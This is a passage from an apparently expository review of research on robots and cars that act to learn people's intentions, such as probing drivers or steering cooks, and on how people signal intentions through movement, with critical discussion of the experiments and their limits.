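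They also ran 46 trials with a real car, a Ford Lincoln MKZ, and a manikin mounted on a remote-controlled car. In one trial, the car approached at 7 metres per second. A camera on a lamp post detected the manikin heading for the crossing, and a fixed rule slowed the car to 3 metres per second. The planner took over at 14 metres. It initially predicted that the pedestrian would go first, so it braked, but the car kept rolling. The manikin then slowed down before the kerb. The planner's prediction shifted towards a cautious pedestrian who would wait, so the car stopped braking, passed slowly and accelerated once it was clear.

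This is consistent with probing but isn't strong evidence for it. The car is rewarded for speed, so it might keep moving even if its planner ignored the pedestrian's intention. Hsu and colleagues did not run the same planner with its belief updates switched off, which would have tested this. They describe only a few of the 46 trials, and Hsu writes in the thesis that trials could not be repeated under identical conditions, which made performance hard to measure. The people operating the manikin had also decided beforehand whether it would cross before or after the car, so the car could not change the intention as it does in the model.

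In a further simulation, the car could flash its headlights to tell the pedestrian to go first. The car flashed often, even though each flash carried a penalty. It recognised a reckless pedestrian sooner than it had without the lights, and both got across more efficiently. A reward for the task alone produced signalling as well. However, Hsu and colleagues programmed the pedestrian to understand the flash, which a real pedestrian may not do.

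### One control with two jobs

The idea behind this kind of planning is much older than driverless cars. Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced the term *dual control* for a control input that both steers a system and helps to identify how it behaves. Braking gently on a road that may be icy does both, because it slows the car and shows how much grip there is. Uncertainty can make such a controller act more cautiously, or more forcefully in order to learn. Feldbaum (1961), in *Dual control theory. IV*, derived a general procedure for finding the best strategy.

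In practice, only very small problems can be solved exactly. Hu and Fisac (2022) explain in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* that the best action depends on what the robot will learn, which depends on the action. One approach is to divide the possible beliefs into a grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of traits. If beliefs about yes-or-no traits are rounded to the nearest percentage point, one trait has 101 possible values and five independent traits have about ten billion combinations.

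Engineers have two main ways around this. *Explicit* dual control adds a reward for information, as Sadigh and colleagues did. *Implicit* dual control keeps the task reward and approximates the equation for V(b). Hu and Fisac's implicit planner updates its belief along a tree of possible futures for the first few steps, then plans the remaining steps as if it will learn nothing more. They point out that a robot following an exact solution would probe people only as far as this improves its expected performance.

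That limit on probing protects people only from harms included in the reward. Like Sadigh and colleagues' car, even a perfect POMDP planner would ignore a driver's fright if that fright didn't lower the car's reward.

### Learning from a careful driver when to probe

Chen, David Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, raised this problem before the crossing study. They argued that a POMDP doesn't model whether people are willing to be probed, so a robot using one may explore too aggressively. People in their driving simulator reported feeling unsafe when a robot car changed lanes very close to them.

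Their planner has to infer whether another driver is aggressive or conservative, and assumes that this stays fixed during the encounter. To save computation, it looks ahead with its current belief unchanged. As in the example with the belief stuck at 50%, such a planner would see no benefit in learning, so Chen and colleagues add a bonus for actions that should change the belief. They then multiply the bonus by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how often a human expert took the same action in a similar situation:

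score = β × p(expert takes action) × expected change in belief + task reward + expected later score

The constant β (beta) sets the overall weight on exploration. Before any demonstrations, the multiplier is about 1% for every action, so the planner has almost no incentive to explore. Once the expert has taken an action five times in a similar situation, the multiplier for that action rises to about 50%.

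Chen and colleagues asked ten licensed drivers aged 22 to 30 to each drive in a simulator eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively, which produced 160 recorded encounters. One of the experimenters controlled the robot car, with instructions to drive carefully. The team used the participants' driving to model how people react and the experimenter's driving to get the multipliers.

The researchers then tested the planner against simulated drivers based on those recordings. They ran each planner 200 times in each of six situations, three in which probing was safe and three in which the cars started close together and the robot car was moving fast. They counted a near miss whenever the cars would have collided within one second at their current speeds.

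Where probing was safe, the planner, with or without the multipliers, reached its goal sooner than one that never explored, and fewer than 2% of runs had near misses. Where probing was unsafe, the planner without multipliers was faster but caused many near misses. At the intersection, its near-miss rate exceeded 35%, a figure Chen and colleagues took from an older study of ordinary urban traffic. With the multipliers, the car mostly waited for the other driver to pass, and its near-miss rate was significantly lower in all three situations.

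The demonstrations made this planner safer, but it is less clear that POMDP planning caused the danger. The unguided car received an exploration bonus on top of its task reward, and the bonus may have caused some of its near misses. The multipliers limit only this bonus, so they do not discourage risky moves that score well on the task alone. The method is also meant to reflect how people feel about being probed, but its data come from one careful experimenter's choices, and Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone how it felt to meet the finished planner.

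### Testing planners that have no information reward

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison missing from the crossing study. It simulates 600 merges for each of several planners, half with a cautious driver in the main lane and half with an aggressive one. Three of the planners account for the other driver's reactions. One of these does not consider what it could learn about the driver, another adds a reward for information, and the third has only a task reward but updates its belief about the driver as it looks ahead.

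| Planner | Merged ahead of the other car | Driving cost (lower is better) | Peak acceleration | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores learning | 24.6% | 109.7 | 1.02 m/s² | 0.43 s |
| Information reward | 47.3% | 80.6 | 1.52 m/s² | 0.43 s |
| Task reward only | 43.0% | 68.9 | 0.93 m/s² | 1.15 s |

None of the planners crashed. The planner with an information reward merged ahead slightly more often than the one with only a task reward, but it drove less smoothly and had a higher cost, which Qi and colleagues attribute to unnecessary probing. In one run, the task-only planner accelerated briefly after 0.6 seconds, detected the other driver yielding, and merged ahead at its preferred speed, while the planners that don't probe merged behind.

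The planner that ignores learning treats cautious and aggressive drivers as equally likely, whatever it has observed. Part of its disadvantage may therefore come from ignoring evidence it gets without probing, rather than from failing to probe. Comparing it with a planner that uses such evidence but never plans to obtain any would show how much each contributes.

The task-only planner also needed more than a second of computing for every 0.05 seconds of driving. Qi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose a planner at each step, and it selected the task-only planner in only 1.4% of steps. The average computing time fell to 0.31 seconds, with nearly the same results. This suggests that probing is rarely useful on the road, even in merges chosen to require interaction.

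Zhu and colleagues extended task-only planning to several lanes and up to five other cars. At a simulated roundabout, their car probes a driver blocking its way to the exit. The car exits if the driver yields and goes round again if not. They used a neural network to settle the easier decisions in advance, which made planning on a highway 2.5 times faster on average. Most plans still took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, too long for a car that has to replan every 0.2 seconds.

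An information reward can also be designed to fade. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) penalise their car for uncertainty about the other driver, and the penalty shrinks as the car learns. The car must also keep a larger safety margin while it is uncertain. In 500 simulated merges, it succeeded 94.6% of the time and crashed 1.2% of the time. Two planners with only a task reward did almost as well, with success rates of 91.4% for Hu and Fisac's, which was adapted for the test, and 92.6% for one by Knaup and colleagues. The gap between the top two is small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues' car gained three to five times as much information as the other two but took slightly longer to merge, which suggests that much of what it learned probably did little to help it merge.

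The changing safety margin seems more valuable. In a separate set of 2,880 simulations, the car crashed in 2.1% of runs when it probed without this margin and in 0.9% with it. A version with a fixed margin crashed least, in 0.5% of runs, but took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 5.6. The changing margin addresses part of Chen and colleagues' worry, because it makes the car most careful when it knows least about the other driver, but it doesn't measure whether that driver minds being probed.

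Newer work on pedestrians separates influencing them from finding out what they intend. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) assumes the car already has an estimate of the pedestrian's intention. Its planner predicts how the car's movement will affect the decision to cross, and checks whether a planned manoeuvre makes the car's yielding obvious enough for the pedestrian to go. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) increases the car's uncertainty by placing the pedestrian behind an obstacle. Its POMDP's hidden state includes whether anyone is there, their position and speed, and how close the car must come before they start to move. The planner uses active inference, the theory behind Pezzulo and Nolfi's maze agent, so a plan's score directly includes the value of the information it is expected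 to provide.

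## A robot that steers people into revealing their goal

A probing car learns about a driver by getting in the way, but a kitchen robot can learn what someone is cooking with less disruption by choosing which jobs to do itself. Salad and stew, for example, both need vegetables. If the robot finishes fetching them, the cook has to move on to another step, such as putting the kale in a bowl or a pan, which reveals the dish.

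Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a planner on this idea and tried it in cooking and hide-and-seek. They call a state a *critical decision point* if different goals call for different next actions there, so the person's next move helps reveal their goal. In most other states, the person would do much the same thing whatever their goal, so the robot learns little by watching. The planner tries to create critical decision points instead of waiting for them.

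### Measuring how revealing a state is

The robot starts with a list of possible goals. For each goal it also has a *policy bank*, a collection of ways in which someone might pursue that goal. Averaging over the bank gives the probability of each next action if that were the person's goal. The robot uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief each time the person acts. It can also use them to find revealing states, by adding up how much every pair of goals disagrees:

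M(s, H) = Σ D(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

Here, s is the state, H is the history of the person's actions, and pᵢ is the distribution over the person's next action under goal i. D can be any symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. A state is a critical decision point if M is above a chosen threshold.

One option for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a cook is making either oatmeal or a parfait. Both need a spoon and oats, but only oatmeal needs salt and only a parfait needs sugar. The cook is equally likely to fetch any of the three things the dish needs. The two distributions differ only over salt and sugar, so D is 1/3. If the robot fetches the spoon, D rises to 1/2. Once the oats are there too, D is 1, and the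 cook's next move will reveal the dish.

If the robot thinks the two dishes equally likely, the information gain from watching the next move is the same three numbers in bits. In general the two measures differ, because M does not depend on what the robot currently believes. Ghose and colleagues see this as an advantage, arguing that a planner guided by its own uncertainty may keep exploring states that are unlikely to reveal the true goal. But M therefore also counts disagreement between two goals that the robot has almost ruled out. In the cooking task, they used a different measure, which compares the robot's belief before and after an imagined series of steps.

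Other researchers have used the same principle for moving robots. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, studied a leader that moves first and a follower that responds. The leader picks the path to which followers with different objectives would respond most differently. In simulation, it identified the follower's objective sooner than a leader that moved at random. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) adds a version in which the leader weighs the information a move would reveal against that move's drawbacks for the leader.

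### How the robot chooses its next step

The kitchen robot imagines a tree of possible futures in which it and the person take turns. It looks four moves ahead and considers only the five likeliest actions at each point, which still gives up to 625 futures. It scores each one, takes the first step towards the best, watches what the person does and plans again. The score is a cost, so the lowest is best:

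cost = λ₁ × task term + λ₂ × informativeness term

The signs in the published formulas are confusing. The general version adds M to the cost, so a robot that followed it literally would avoid the revealing states it is supposed to seek. The cooking version also adds a score for how general the robot's steps are, meaning how many of the known ways of cooking include them, although the robot is supposed to prefer general steps. The surrounding explanations make clear that the cost should fall as the robot's steps become more general and as the expected change in its belief grows. The generality score therefore needs a minus sign, but the belief term in the cooking version already has the right effect because Ghose and colleagues compare beliefs using cosine similarity, which is lower when two beliefs differ more.

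In the cooking task, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10. Ghose and colleagues chose these weights by experiment, as Sadigh and colleagues did for their car.

### Thirty recipes

The robot and a person can make 30 dishes, which are varieties of pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie and parfait. They take turns doing one step each, starting with the person. Either can do any step, and every step takes equally long. Neither can skip a turn, and neither can repeat a completed step.

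These rules allow the robot to steer the person. In one example from the paper, the robot infers from the person's first step that the dish is probably a parfait or oatmeal. It fetches a spoon, which is useful either way. The person now has to act and can no longer fetch the spoon, so the next step is to get salt for oatmeal or sugar for a parfait. The person gets sugar, so the robot concludes that the dish is a parfait and fetches a glass to serve it in.

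Fetching the spoon is both a pragmatic and an epistemic action. It moves the meal forward and makes the person's next move easier to interpret, and it takes no extra time because somebody had to fetch the spoon anyway. Fetching the salt would have had a good chance of wasting a turn.

Ghose and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate which dish the person is making, using 300,000 sequences of steps, 10,000 for each recipe. It correctly identified the recipe in 83.86% of the sequences held back for testing. They then ran the planner and three alternatives with simulated cooks, three times for each recipe. A meal takes 18.7 steps on average if nobody wastes any.

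The simulated cooks never made mistakes, so every extra step was a wasted turn by the robot. Since the robot takes half the turns, we can estimate what share of its turns it wasted.

| Planner | Extra steps per meal | Share of the robot's turns wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues' full method | 0.70 | 7% |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 | 55% |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 67% |
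| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

With the full method, the robot usually made its first correct guess about the dish in the first third of the meal. It made its last wrong guess around the middle, earlier than with the other methods. Despite its wrong guesses, it wasted less than one step, because a general step is often useful even when the robot has guessed the wrong dish.

### Why the other planners wasted steps

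Information-gain maximisation adapts to recipes the method that Sadigh and colleagues developed for their car. According to Ghose and colleagues, it fails because it narrows down the possibilities too quickly. It rewards the robot for becoming more certain, whether or not its belief is correct, so the robot commits to specific steps early. In one trial, the robot fetched an onion for a recipe that turned out to be a smoothie.

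The version without history judges how revealing each state is without considering what the person has already done. This is a serious handicap in cooking, where the same step can mean different things at different points in a recipe. The robot fetched a glass and then a mixing spoon, a combination that no recipe on its list uses. This version is intended to differ from the full method only in ignoring history, so comparing the two gives the clearest evidence about what makes the full method work.

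*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced *Bayesian Delegation* for a different problem, in which several agents all know the recipe and have to work out who is doing which part. The agents move at the same time, and two of them can share a job. On that problem, pairs using it finished in 35 time steps on average, compared with 71 for pairs that ignored what their partner was doing.

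Ghose and colleagues had to change the method considerably. Their version doesn't know the recipe, takes turns with the person, and looks two moves ahead instead of four. It earns a reward for each step that fits the most likely dish. Because many recipes begin alike, its first guesses are poor, but it still acts on them. In the smoothie trial, it poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender and added lettuce. A robot that wastes three-quarters of its turns is a weak comparison, so we can learn little from the result about how well Bayesian Delegation works in the setting it was made for.

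Ghose and colleagues also tested each half of their cost function alone, and neither did as well as both together. A robot that only preferred general steps was good at identifying the dish but wasted many steps. Surprisingly, a robot that only tried to change its belief wasted fewer steps but was poor at identifying the dish.

The robot probably steers the person by taking general steps, which leaves the person with the specific ones. A robot that only takes general steps eventually runs out of those this dish needs, and then presumably fetches things common in other recipes. The informativeness term seems to help the robot choose useful steps but to do little to steer the person. If so, the robot mostly brings about critical decision points without having to look for them.

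It is also unclear how much steering improves on careful watching. The 2026 tests have no baseline that only watches and updates its belief with a model of how goals change. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) includes such a baseline, a passive filter, and compares it with a newer steering method on the same 30 recipes. When the simulated cook's goal stayed fixed, both settled on the right dish at about the midpoint of the meal. The filter settled sooner than information-gain maximisation and the older version of critical decision points, which both influence the cook. Steering may still save steps, but this result casts doubt on whether a robot must steer to learn early what a cook with a fixed goal is making.

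The group also tested the planner on a real robot arm, which cooked with a researcher using artificial ingredients. The researcher always began with the same step and described each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the full method took one extra step and the other methods took seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, the full method took three extra steps because it fetched berries for a similar parfait with fruit, and the others took eight to ten. These two meals show that the planner can run on a physical robot, but they are too few to measure how well it works.

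### Frightening a hider into view

An opponent in a game, unlike a cook, might have reason to conceal its goal. In Ghose and colleagues' version of hide-and-seek, both players are small wheeled robots that see only what is in front of them. The hider heads for a hiding place along one of six to eight possible routes. The seeker knows all the routes but not which one the hider is following, and it often can't see the hider.

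The seeker first maps the critical decision points, which are mostly places where the routes split. It can do this before the game because this version ignores history. When it spots the hider, it looks five moves ahead and prefers futures in which the hider ends up near one of these points and the seeker ends up near the hider. Both terms are distances, so minimising the cost works here without a change of sign. The planner then divides the cost by the probability that the hider is on that route. A route with a 10% probability therefore has its cost multiplied by ten, which makes the seeker plan mainly for the likeliest routes.

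The seeker influences the hider by letting itself be seen. A hider that sees the seeker drops its route and makes a fixed evasive manoeuvre, then carries on once it is out of sight. Its movement during the manoeuvre reveals little about where it was going. The seeker therefore shows itself just long enough to drive the hider towards a place where routes split, then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes. Once the seeker knows the route, it can intercept the hider.

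Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, study an observer that also acts to work out a goal, but they assume the other agent doesn't know about the observer and isn't affected by it. Their observer can only choose where to look. For example, it learns more from a monitor on a path that leads to one goal than from a monitor on a path shared by several. Ghose and colleagues' seeker goes further by using the hider's reaction to move it to a better place for watching.

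They compared it with a seeker that explored at random and one that chased the hider whenever it was visible. Both also updated their beliefs about the route. In simulation, the steering seeker caught the hider fastest in all four test environments, with 20 games in each. In a real room, over five games on each of six routes, it needed 27 time steps on average, compared with about 66 for the random seeker and 51 for the chaser. *Planning with Critical Decision Points*, by Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues, had already reported the same physical results in 2024.

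The chaser did badly because it kept coming into view, which set off the evasive manoeuvre again and spoiled its estimate of the route. The steering seeker both drives the hider towards revealing places and stays out of sight at the right moment. A third seeker that stayed out of sight and watched, without driving the hider, would have shown how much each of these contributes. Ghose and colleagues measured how long the seeker took to catch the hider. They did not measure how accurately it identified the route, because it saw the hider too irregularly for them to compare its guesses step by step. Their explanation that the steering seeker won by learning the route sooner is plausible, but they based it on watching the games.

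The hider keeps its goal secret but never tries to mislead the seeker, and Ghose and colleagues did not test their seeker against one that does. A deceptive hider could take the wrong turning where the routes split, wait until the seeker had gone to intercept it, and double back. The seeker would read that turning as strong evidence for the wrong route, so a critical decision point could be the best place to mislead it. *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this problem with an agent that infers an opponent's intention while allowing for deception. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) covers the opposite problem, planning paths that conceal a destination from an observer that learns from one encounter to the next.

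### What happens with real people

Nobody outside the research team took part in any of the 2026 experiments. The cooks and hiders were either simulated or played by a researcher, who in hide-and-seek had to follow one of the routes on the seeker's list. The researcher also knew what the robot was trying to do. Someone who didn't know this might think the robot fetched a spoon because it had understood, or might fetch a second spoon. Ghose and colleagues report who played these parts but do not discuss it as a limitation.

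They acknowledge several other limits. Their method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. It needs a list of possible goals with a policy bank for each, and a task that divides into separate states. They also mention that players must take turns, cannot wait and, in the cooking task, cannot repeat a step. They present these as simplifications to relax later, but steering depends heavily on the ban on waiting. A real cook who isn't ready to choose between salt and sugar can pause, wash a pan or let the robot take another turn.

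The group has started to relax some of these assumptions. In *I've Changed My Mind*, simulated cooks switched dishes partway through, and some made a mistake in 10% of their steps. Information-gain maximisation and the older version of critical decision points both did poorly because they often missed the switch. The new method checks whether the person's past steps still fit any one recipe. If they don't, it assumes that the goal has changed and works out which earlier steps could still be relevant. It recognised the new dish sooner than the passive filter did. In a demonstration with a researcher as the cook, the researcher had been making a berry smoothie but then put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and the robot switched to helping with a parfait.

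Steering may also place a burden on the person. Ghose and colleagues justify learning from actions partly by saying that a robot's follow-up questions are a burden, but they don't measure the burden of being steered or list it among their limitations. They count all extra steps equally. In their kitchen, the robot tends to take the steps that need no decision and leave the person with those that do. A cook who has already settled on a recipe loses little, since they would have had to take those steps eventually, but one who is still deciding has to choose sooner, without knowing that the robot has arranged it.

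Asking may be less trouble. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) gave a robot the same kind of recipe list along with the person's stated food preferences. When it could ask questions, the robot made no mistakes in simulation, and it averaged about 1.2 questions per meal.

A little evidence comes from real users of a different system. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, studied people steering a robot arm with a joystick or switches in a headrest. These devices can control only one or two directions of movement at a time, so the user must keep switching modes. The arm helps more once it can predict with confidence what the user is reaching for. Pressing a button made the arm select the mode in which the user's next movement should best reveal the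 target.

Eight people tried it. Those using the headrest needed significantly fewer button presses than when they did all the switching themselves, but people did not finish significantly faster with either device. Trials with the new button failed slightly more often (12 of 160, compared with 2 of 96), though with so few failures the difference could be chance. On average, participants rated how much they liked using the modes the arm chose at 5 out of 7. They knew what the button was for and could decide when to press it, though they had to use it at least once in each trial. The cooks in Ghose and colleagues' kitchen have no such choice, because the robot steers them from its first move.

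## How people signal through the way they move

The kitchen robot arranges the work so that a cook's next step reveals which dish they are making. People who work together often make their own plans easier to read. Someone carrying one end of a table can push it firmly towards the window, which moves the table and also tells the person at the other end where it is going. In *The body talks*, a review of this research, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues call a signal that is part of a practical action *sensorimotor communication*. Unlike speech, it needs no shared code and uses the same channel as the task, in this case the force on the table.

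The push is implicit communication because it also moves the table. It is a social epistemic action only if the person pushes that way partly to inform their partner.

### What a readable movement costs

*Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) proposes a theory of when people signal like this. The theory assumes that partners try to make the whole task succeed, not just their own part of it. A volleyball player may exaggerate a pass to the left so that a teammate recognises it sooner, even if the movement is awkward and the pass is more likely to miss.

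In the theory, the performer has an ordinary way of making each movement, which varies a little from one attempt to the next. To signal, the performer avoids versions that could easily belong to a different action. In outline, the performer chooses the amount of signalling, λ, that minimises

KL(q ‖ p) + f(θ − r)

Here p is the distribution of the performer's ordinary movements and q is the distribution of their movements when signalling. The cost of signalling is represented by KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p and is zero if they are the same. The performer also estimates r, the probability that the partner will assign to the correct action. The partner accepts an answer when its probability reaches θ, and the penalty f grows as r falls further below θ.

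Suppose two people must grasp the same end of a bottle, but only one of them, the leader, knows which end. With invented numbers, the leader's hand usually peaks at 24 cm when reaching for the top and 20 cm when reaching for the bottom, with a standard deviation of 4 cm in each case. The other person, the follower, knows these habits and uses Bayes' rule. If the leader is reaching for the top, aiming higher has these effects:

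| Typical peak height | Cost (KL, in nats) | Follower's belief in "top", starting at 50% | Follower's belief in "top", starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 cm (ordinary) | 0 | 62% | 97% |
| 28 cm | 0.5 | 82% | 99% |
| 32 cm | 2 | 92% | 99.6% |

The first extra 4 cm raises an undecided follower's confidence by 20 percentage points, at a cost of 0.5. The next 4 cm adds 10 points and costs another 1.5. If the follower needs to be 80% sure, the leader should aim for about 28 cm. A follower who is already 95% sure needs no signal.

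The cost term is a rough substitute for effort, because it penalises any unusual movement, whether or not it is tiring. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that they left out biomechanics. The formula also has no term for how much a failed grasp would matter, so it can't show whether a signal is worthwhile, whereas the merging driver's calculation could show this for a probe. They suggest restating the theory in terms of rewards, which would fix this problem.

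In the simulations, an observer recognised an action sooner when the performer signalled. The signalling movement differed most from the ordinary one early on, when the two possible actions looked alike, and became more like it near the end, when the hand had to arrive in the right place.

### Leaders and followers grasping a bottle

The bottle example comes from *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, in which Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) recorded the right-hand movements of pairs of people who had to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment. The leader knew whether to grasp the top or the bottom, while the follower knew only whether to copy the leader or do the opposite. Compared with a baseline condition where nobody needed a signal, leaders raised their arms higher when reaching for the top and kept them lower when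 reaching for the bottom.

Pezzulo and colleagues fitted their model to these movements. The model reproduced the leaders' paths poorly until signalling was included, which cut its error almost to zero. It did best when λ could change from moment to moment. This is modest support for the theory, since a model that can adjust λ at every step should fit most smooth curves well, whether or not people weigh costs against benefits.

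A better test is whether leaders send a specific message or simply exaggerate. In Vesper and Richardson's experiment, reported in *The body talks*, a leader and a follower had to press the same button together, but only the leader knew which of the four it was. Leaders altered their movements differently for different buttons, as expected if they were showing the follower which one to press. General exaggeration might have drawn the follower's attention, but it would not have identified the button.

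Followers in the bottle experiment tended to imitate the leader, even when the task required the opposite grasp and imitation made the pair do worse. Signalling may therefore have a drawback that the theory leaves out. When a leader lifts an arm unusually high, the follower learns where the leader is reaching, but may also start lifting their own arm when it should go down.

### Signalling fades as the partner learns

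If people signal to reduce a partner's uncertainty, they should stop when little uncertainty is left. Pezzulo and Dindo (2011), in *What should I do next?*, tested this with the Tower Game, in which a person and a computer built a tower of coloured blocks together. Only the person knew the pattern, such as alternating red and blue. People considered the computer's uncertainty when deciding whether to signal. Pezzulo and Vesper (2016), in *Using sensorimotor communication to enhance on-line social interactions*, summarise the result as people signalling only when the partner stood to gain information.

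Maisto and colleagues cite this experiment as the human counterpart of their simulated maze, in which a leader can take a longer route to show a follower where to go. They report that people were likely to choose the direct option only when they thought the follower's uncertainty was very low, and that their simulated leader behaved similarly. They describe the human task as a "joint maze", but the 2011 experiment used the Tower Game. The similarity is therefore between behaviour in two different tasks, which is weaker evidence for the model than a match in the same maze would be. The experiment is also useful because the partner was a computer, which used people's moves as cues to what they were building and chose its own blocks to fit.

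Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015), in *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, looked for the same change between two people. They returned to the bottle task and had pairs repeat it over 552 trials in eight blocks. The leader's movements came in threes that followed rules the follower could learn. Under one rule, the third movement repeated the first, as in up-down-up or down-down-down. Followers could not predict the first two movements, but they could predict the third once they had learned the rule.

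The researchers then compared several explanations for how much the leader signalled on each trial. One was that signalling didn't depend on anything that had happened. Others linked it to the time between the partners' grasps of the bottle on earlier trials, or only on the third trial of each sequence, when a follower who knew the rule should be on time. Another linked it to how the follower was moving at that moment. Leaders' signalling depended on past trials, while followers' imitation depended more on what the leader was doing at the time. *The body talks* adds that leaders usually stopped signalling once they inferred that the follower had learned the rule.

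Candidi and colleagues also found that the way leaders signalled improved the pair's later performance. Pezzulo and Vesper report that the model based on third trials, where a good leader can save effort, predicted performance especially well. This link is a correlation, though, and a quick follower could both improve the pair's timing and help the leader see when to stop.

People who know more than their partners don't always have more influence over them. The same review describes a study by Badino and colleagues in which only the first violinist of a string quartet knew about changes to the score. The first violinist's influence on the others fell, while the group became more coordinated. The review suggests that thousands of hours of rehearsal may leave expert musicians little room to change how they work together.

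### When the sender has to pay

In the bottle task, researchers can only estimate the cost of an exaggerated movement. Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015) built the cost into their experiment in *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*. Two players jointly controlled movement on a plane, each along one dimension. The sender knew where a hidden target was, and the receiver wanted to find out. The sender could reveal the target's location by how they moved, but revealing movements were costly.

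Leibfried and colleagues analysed this as a *signalling game*, a model that economists and biologists also use, in which one player has private information and the other reacts to what that player does. They looked for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a *separating equilibrium*, the sender moves differently for each target, so the receiver can work out which target it is. In a *pooling equilibrium*, the sender moves the same way for every target, so the receiver learns nothing. In intermediate cases, such as a sender with four targets but only a high and a low movement, the sender has to use the same movement for more than one target. *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Reasoning Meets Signaling Game for Emergent Semantic Communications* (2022) calls this partial pooling.

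A simpler game with invented numbers shows why cost and uncertainty matter. There are two equally likely targets, and both players earn 10 points if the receiver picks the right one. The receiver has a private hint that is right with probability h. The sender can move neutrally for free or make a revealing movement that costs c points. If the receiver trusts revealing movements and otherwise follows the hint, signalling is worth 10 − c to the sender and moving neutrally is worth 10h. The sender should therefore signal if

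c < 10 × (1 − h)

If the receiver's hint is no better than a coin toss, the sender should spend up to 5 points on a signal. If the hint is right 90% of the time, the sender should spend at most 1 point. So a 3-point signal is worth sending in the first case but not in the second.

This game also has a pooling equilibrium, however little effort the signal takes. If the receiver ignores the sender's movements, the sender gains nothing from the extra effort of signalling, and if the sender always moves neutrally, the receiver has no reason to watch. The players can be stuck in this equilibrium even when signalling would make both better off. *Game theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests* finds both kinds of equilibrium in every signalling game it considers, including those where the players want the same thing.

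Leibfried and colleagues found both kinds among their players, whose aims differed. As their model predicted, senders signalled less when signalling cost more or when the receiver was less uncertain. This is the most direct evidence that people weigh the cost of a signal against a partner's need for it, because the researchers varied both. It is less clear how far the result carries over to ordinary movement, since people may weigh a cost set by a game differently from the effort of a slightly awkward reach. The pooling pairs are also ambiguous, since a sender might stay neutral because signals are too costly or because the receiver has never responded to one.

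### Is the movement meant to inform?

People also change how they move in joint tasks for other reasons, such as making their own part easier to control. *The body talks* describes an experiment in which people had to press buttons in time with a partner, without feedback about the partner's presses. Their reaction times varied less than when they acted alone, which made them more predictable, and steadier pairs were better coordinated. But someone might settle into a steady rhythm to control their own timing, without thinking about what the partner knows.

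In another experiment, two people tried to land at the same moment after jumping different distances. They knew each other's distances but could not see each other. The person with the shorter jump waited longer before taking off. This helped the pair, but it cannot have been a signal, because the partner could not observe it before jumping. People can also coordinate by reacting to each other. When two people tapped their fingers in time and could hear each other, each adjusted to the other's last tap, and neither took the lead. They stayed in time with each other as closely as a person does with a metronome.

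Some movements inform a partner even though people make them for their own purposes. In *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions*, Cheng, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) study how gaze and hand movements fit together when one player rearranges objects on a table and another responds. They point out that people usually look at an object before they handle it. The look helps guide the player's own hand, but a partner who notices it can tell which object is next.

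It can be hard to tell why someone moves a certain way, even when the movement seems meant for a partner. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, a 2020 paper on what sensorimotor communication is for, describes expert pianists who raised their fingers higher when they could hear less of a duet, and treats this as a visual signal that made up for the missing sound. But a pianist who hears less might also lift their fingers higher to feel their own timing better.

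This kind of explanation fits the bottle experiment less well. The leader has to make the same reach whether or not the follower knows the target, so a leader concerned only with control should move the same way in both cases. But an uncertain follower may hesitate, and the leader might be reacting to that. Candidi and colleagues' results count against that possibility, because leaders' signalling depended on earlier trials rather than on how the follower was moving at the time. Vesper and Richardson's button-specific movements and Leibfried and colleagues' effect of cost are also hard to explain by control or reactions to hesitation alone.

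Together, these experiments are good evidence that people adjust their movements to what a partner needs to know, but they don't show that people do so knowingly. Pezzulo and his co-authors use "intentional" to mean that signalling results from weighing costs and benefits, which need not be done consciously. *The body talks* treats flexibility as the mark of intentional signalling, but an unconscious habit that responds to a partner's mistakes could be flexible too. The reviewers therefore recommend testing directly whether senders mean to communicate and whether their partners recognise that intention.

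Senders may not need to reason in much detail about what their partner believes. *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* (2025) studies a game in which a sender draws a path on a grid to show a receiver a hidden destination. It proposes that senders can succeed by doing something unexpected. An odd detour, for example, might draw the receiver's attention to a square.

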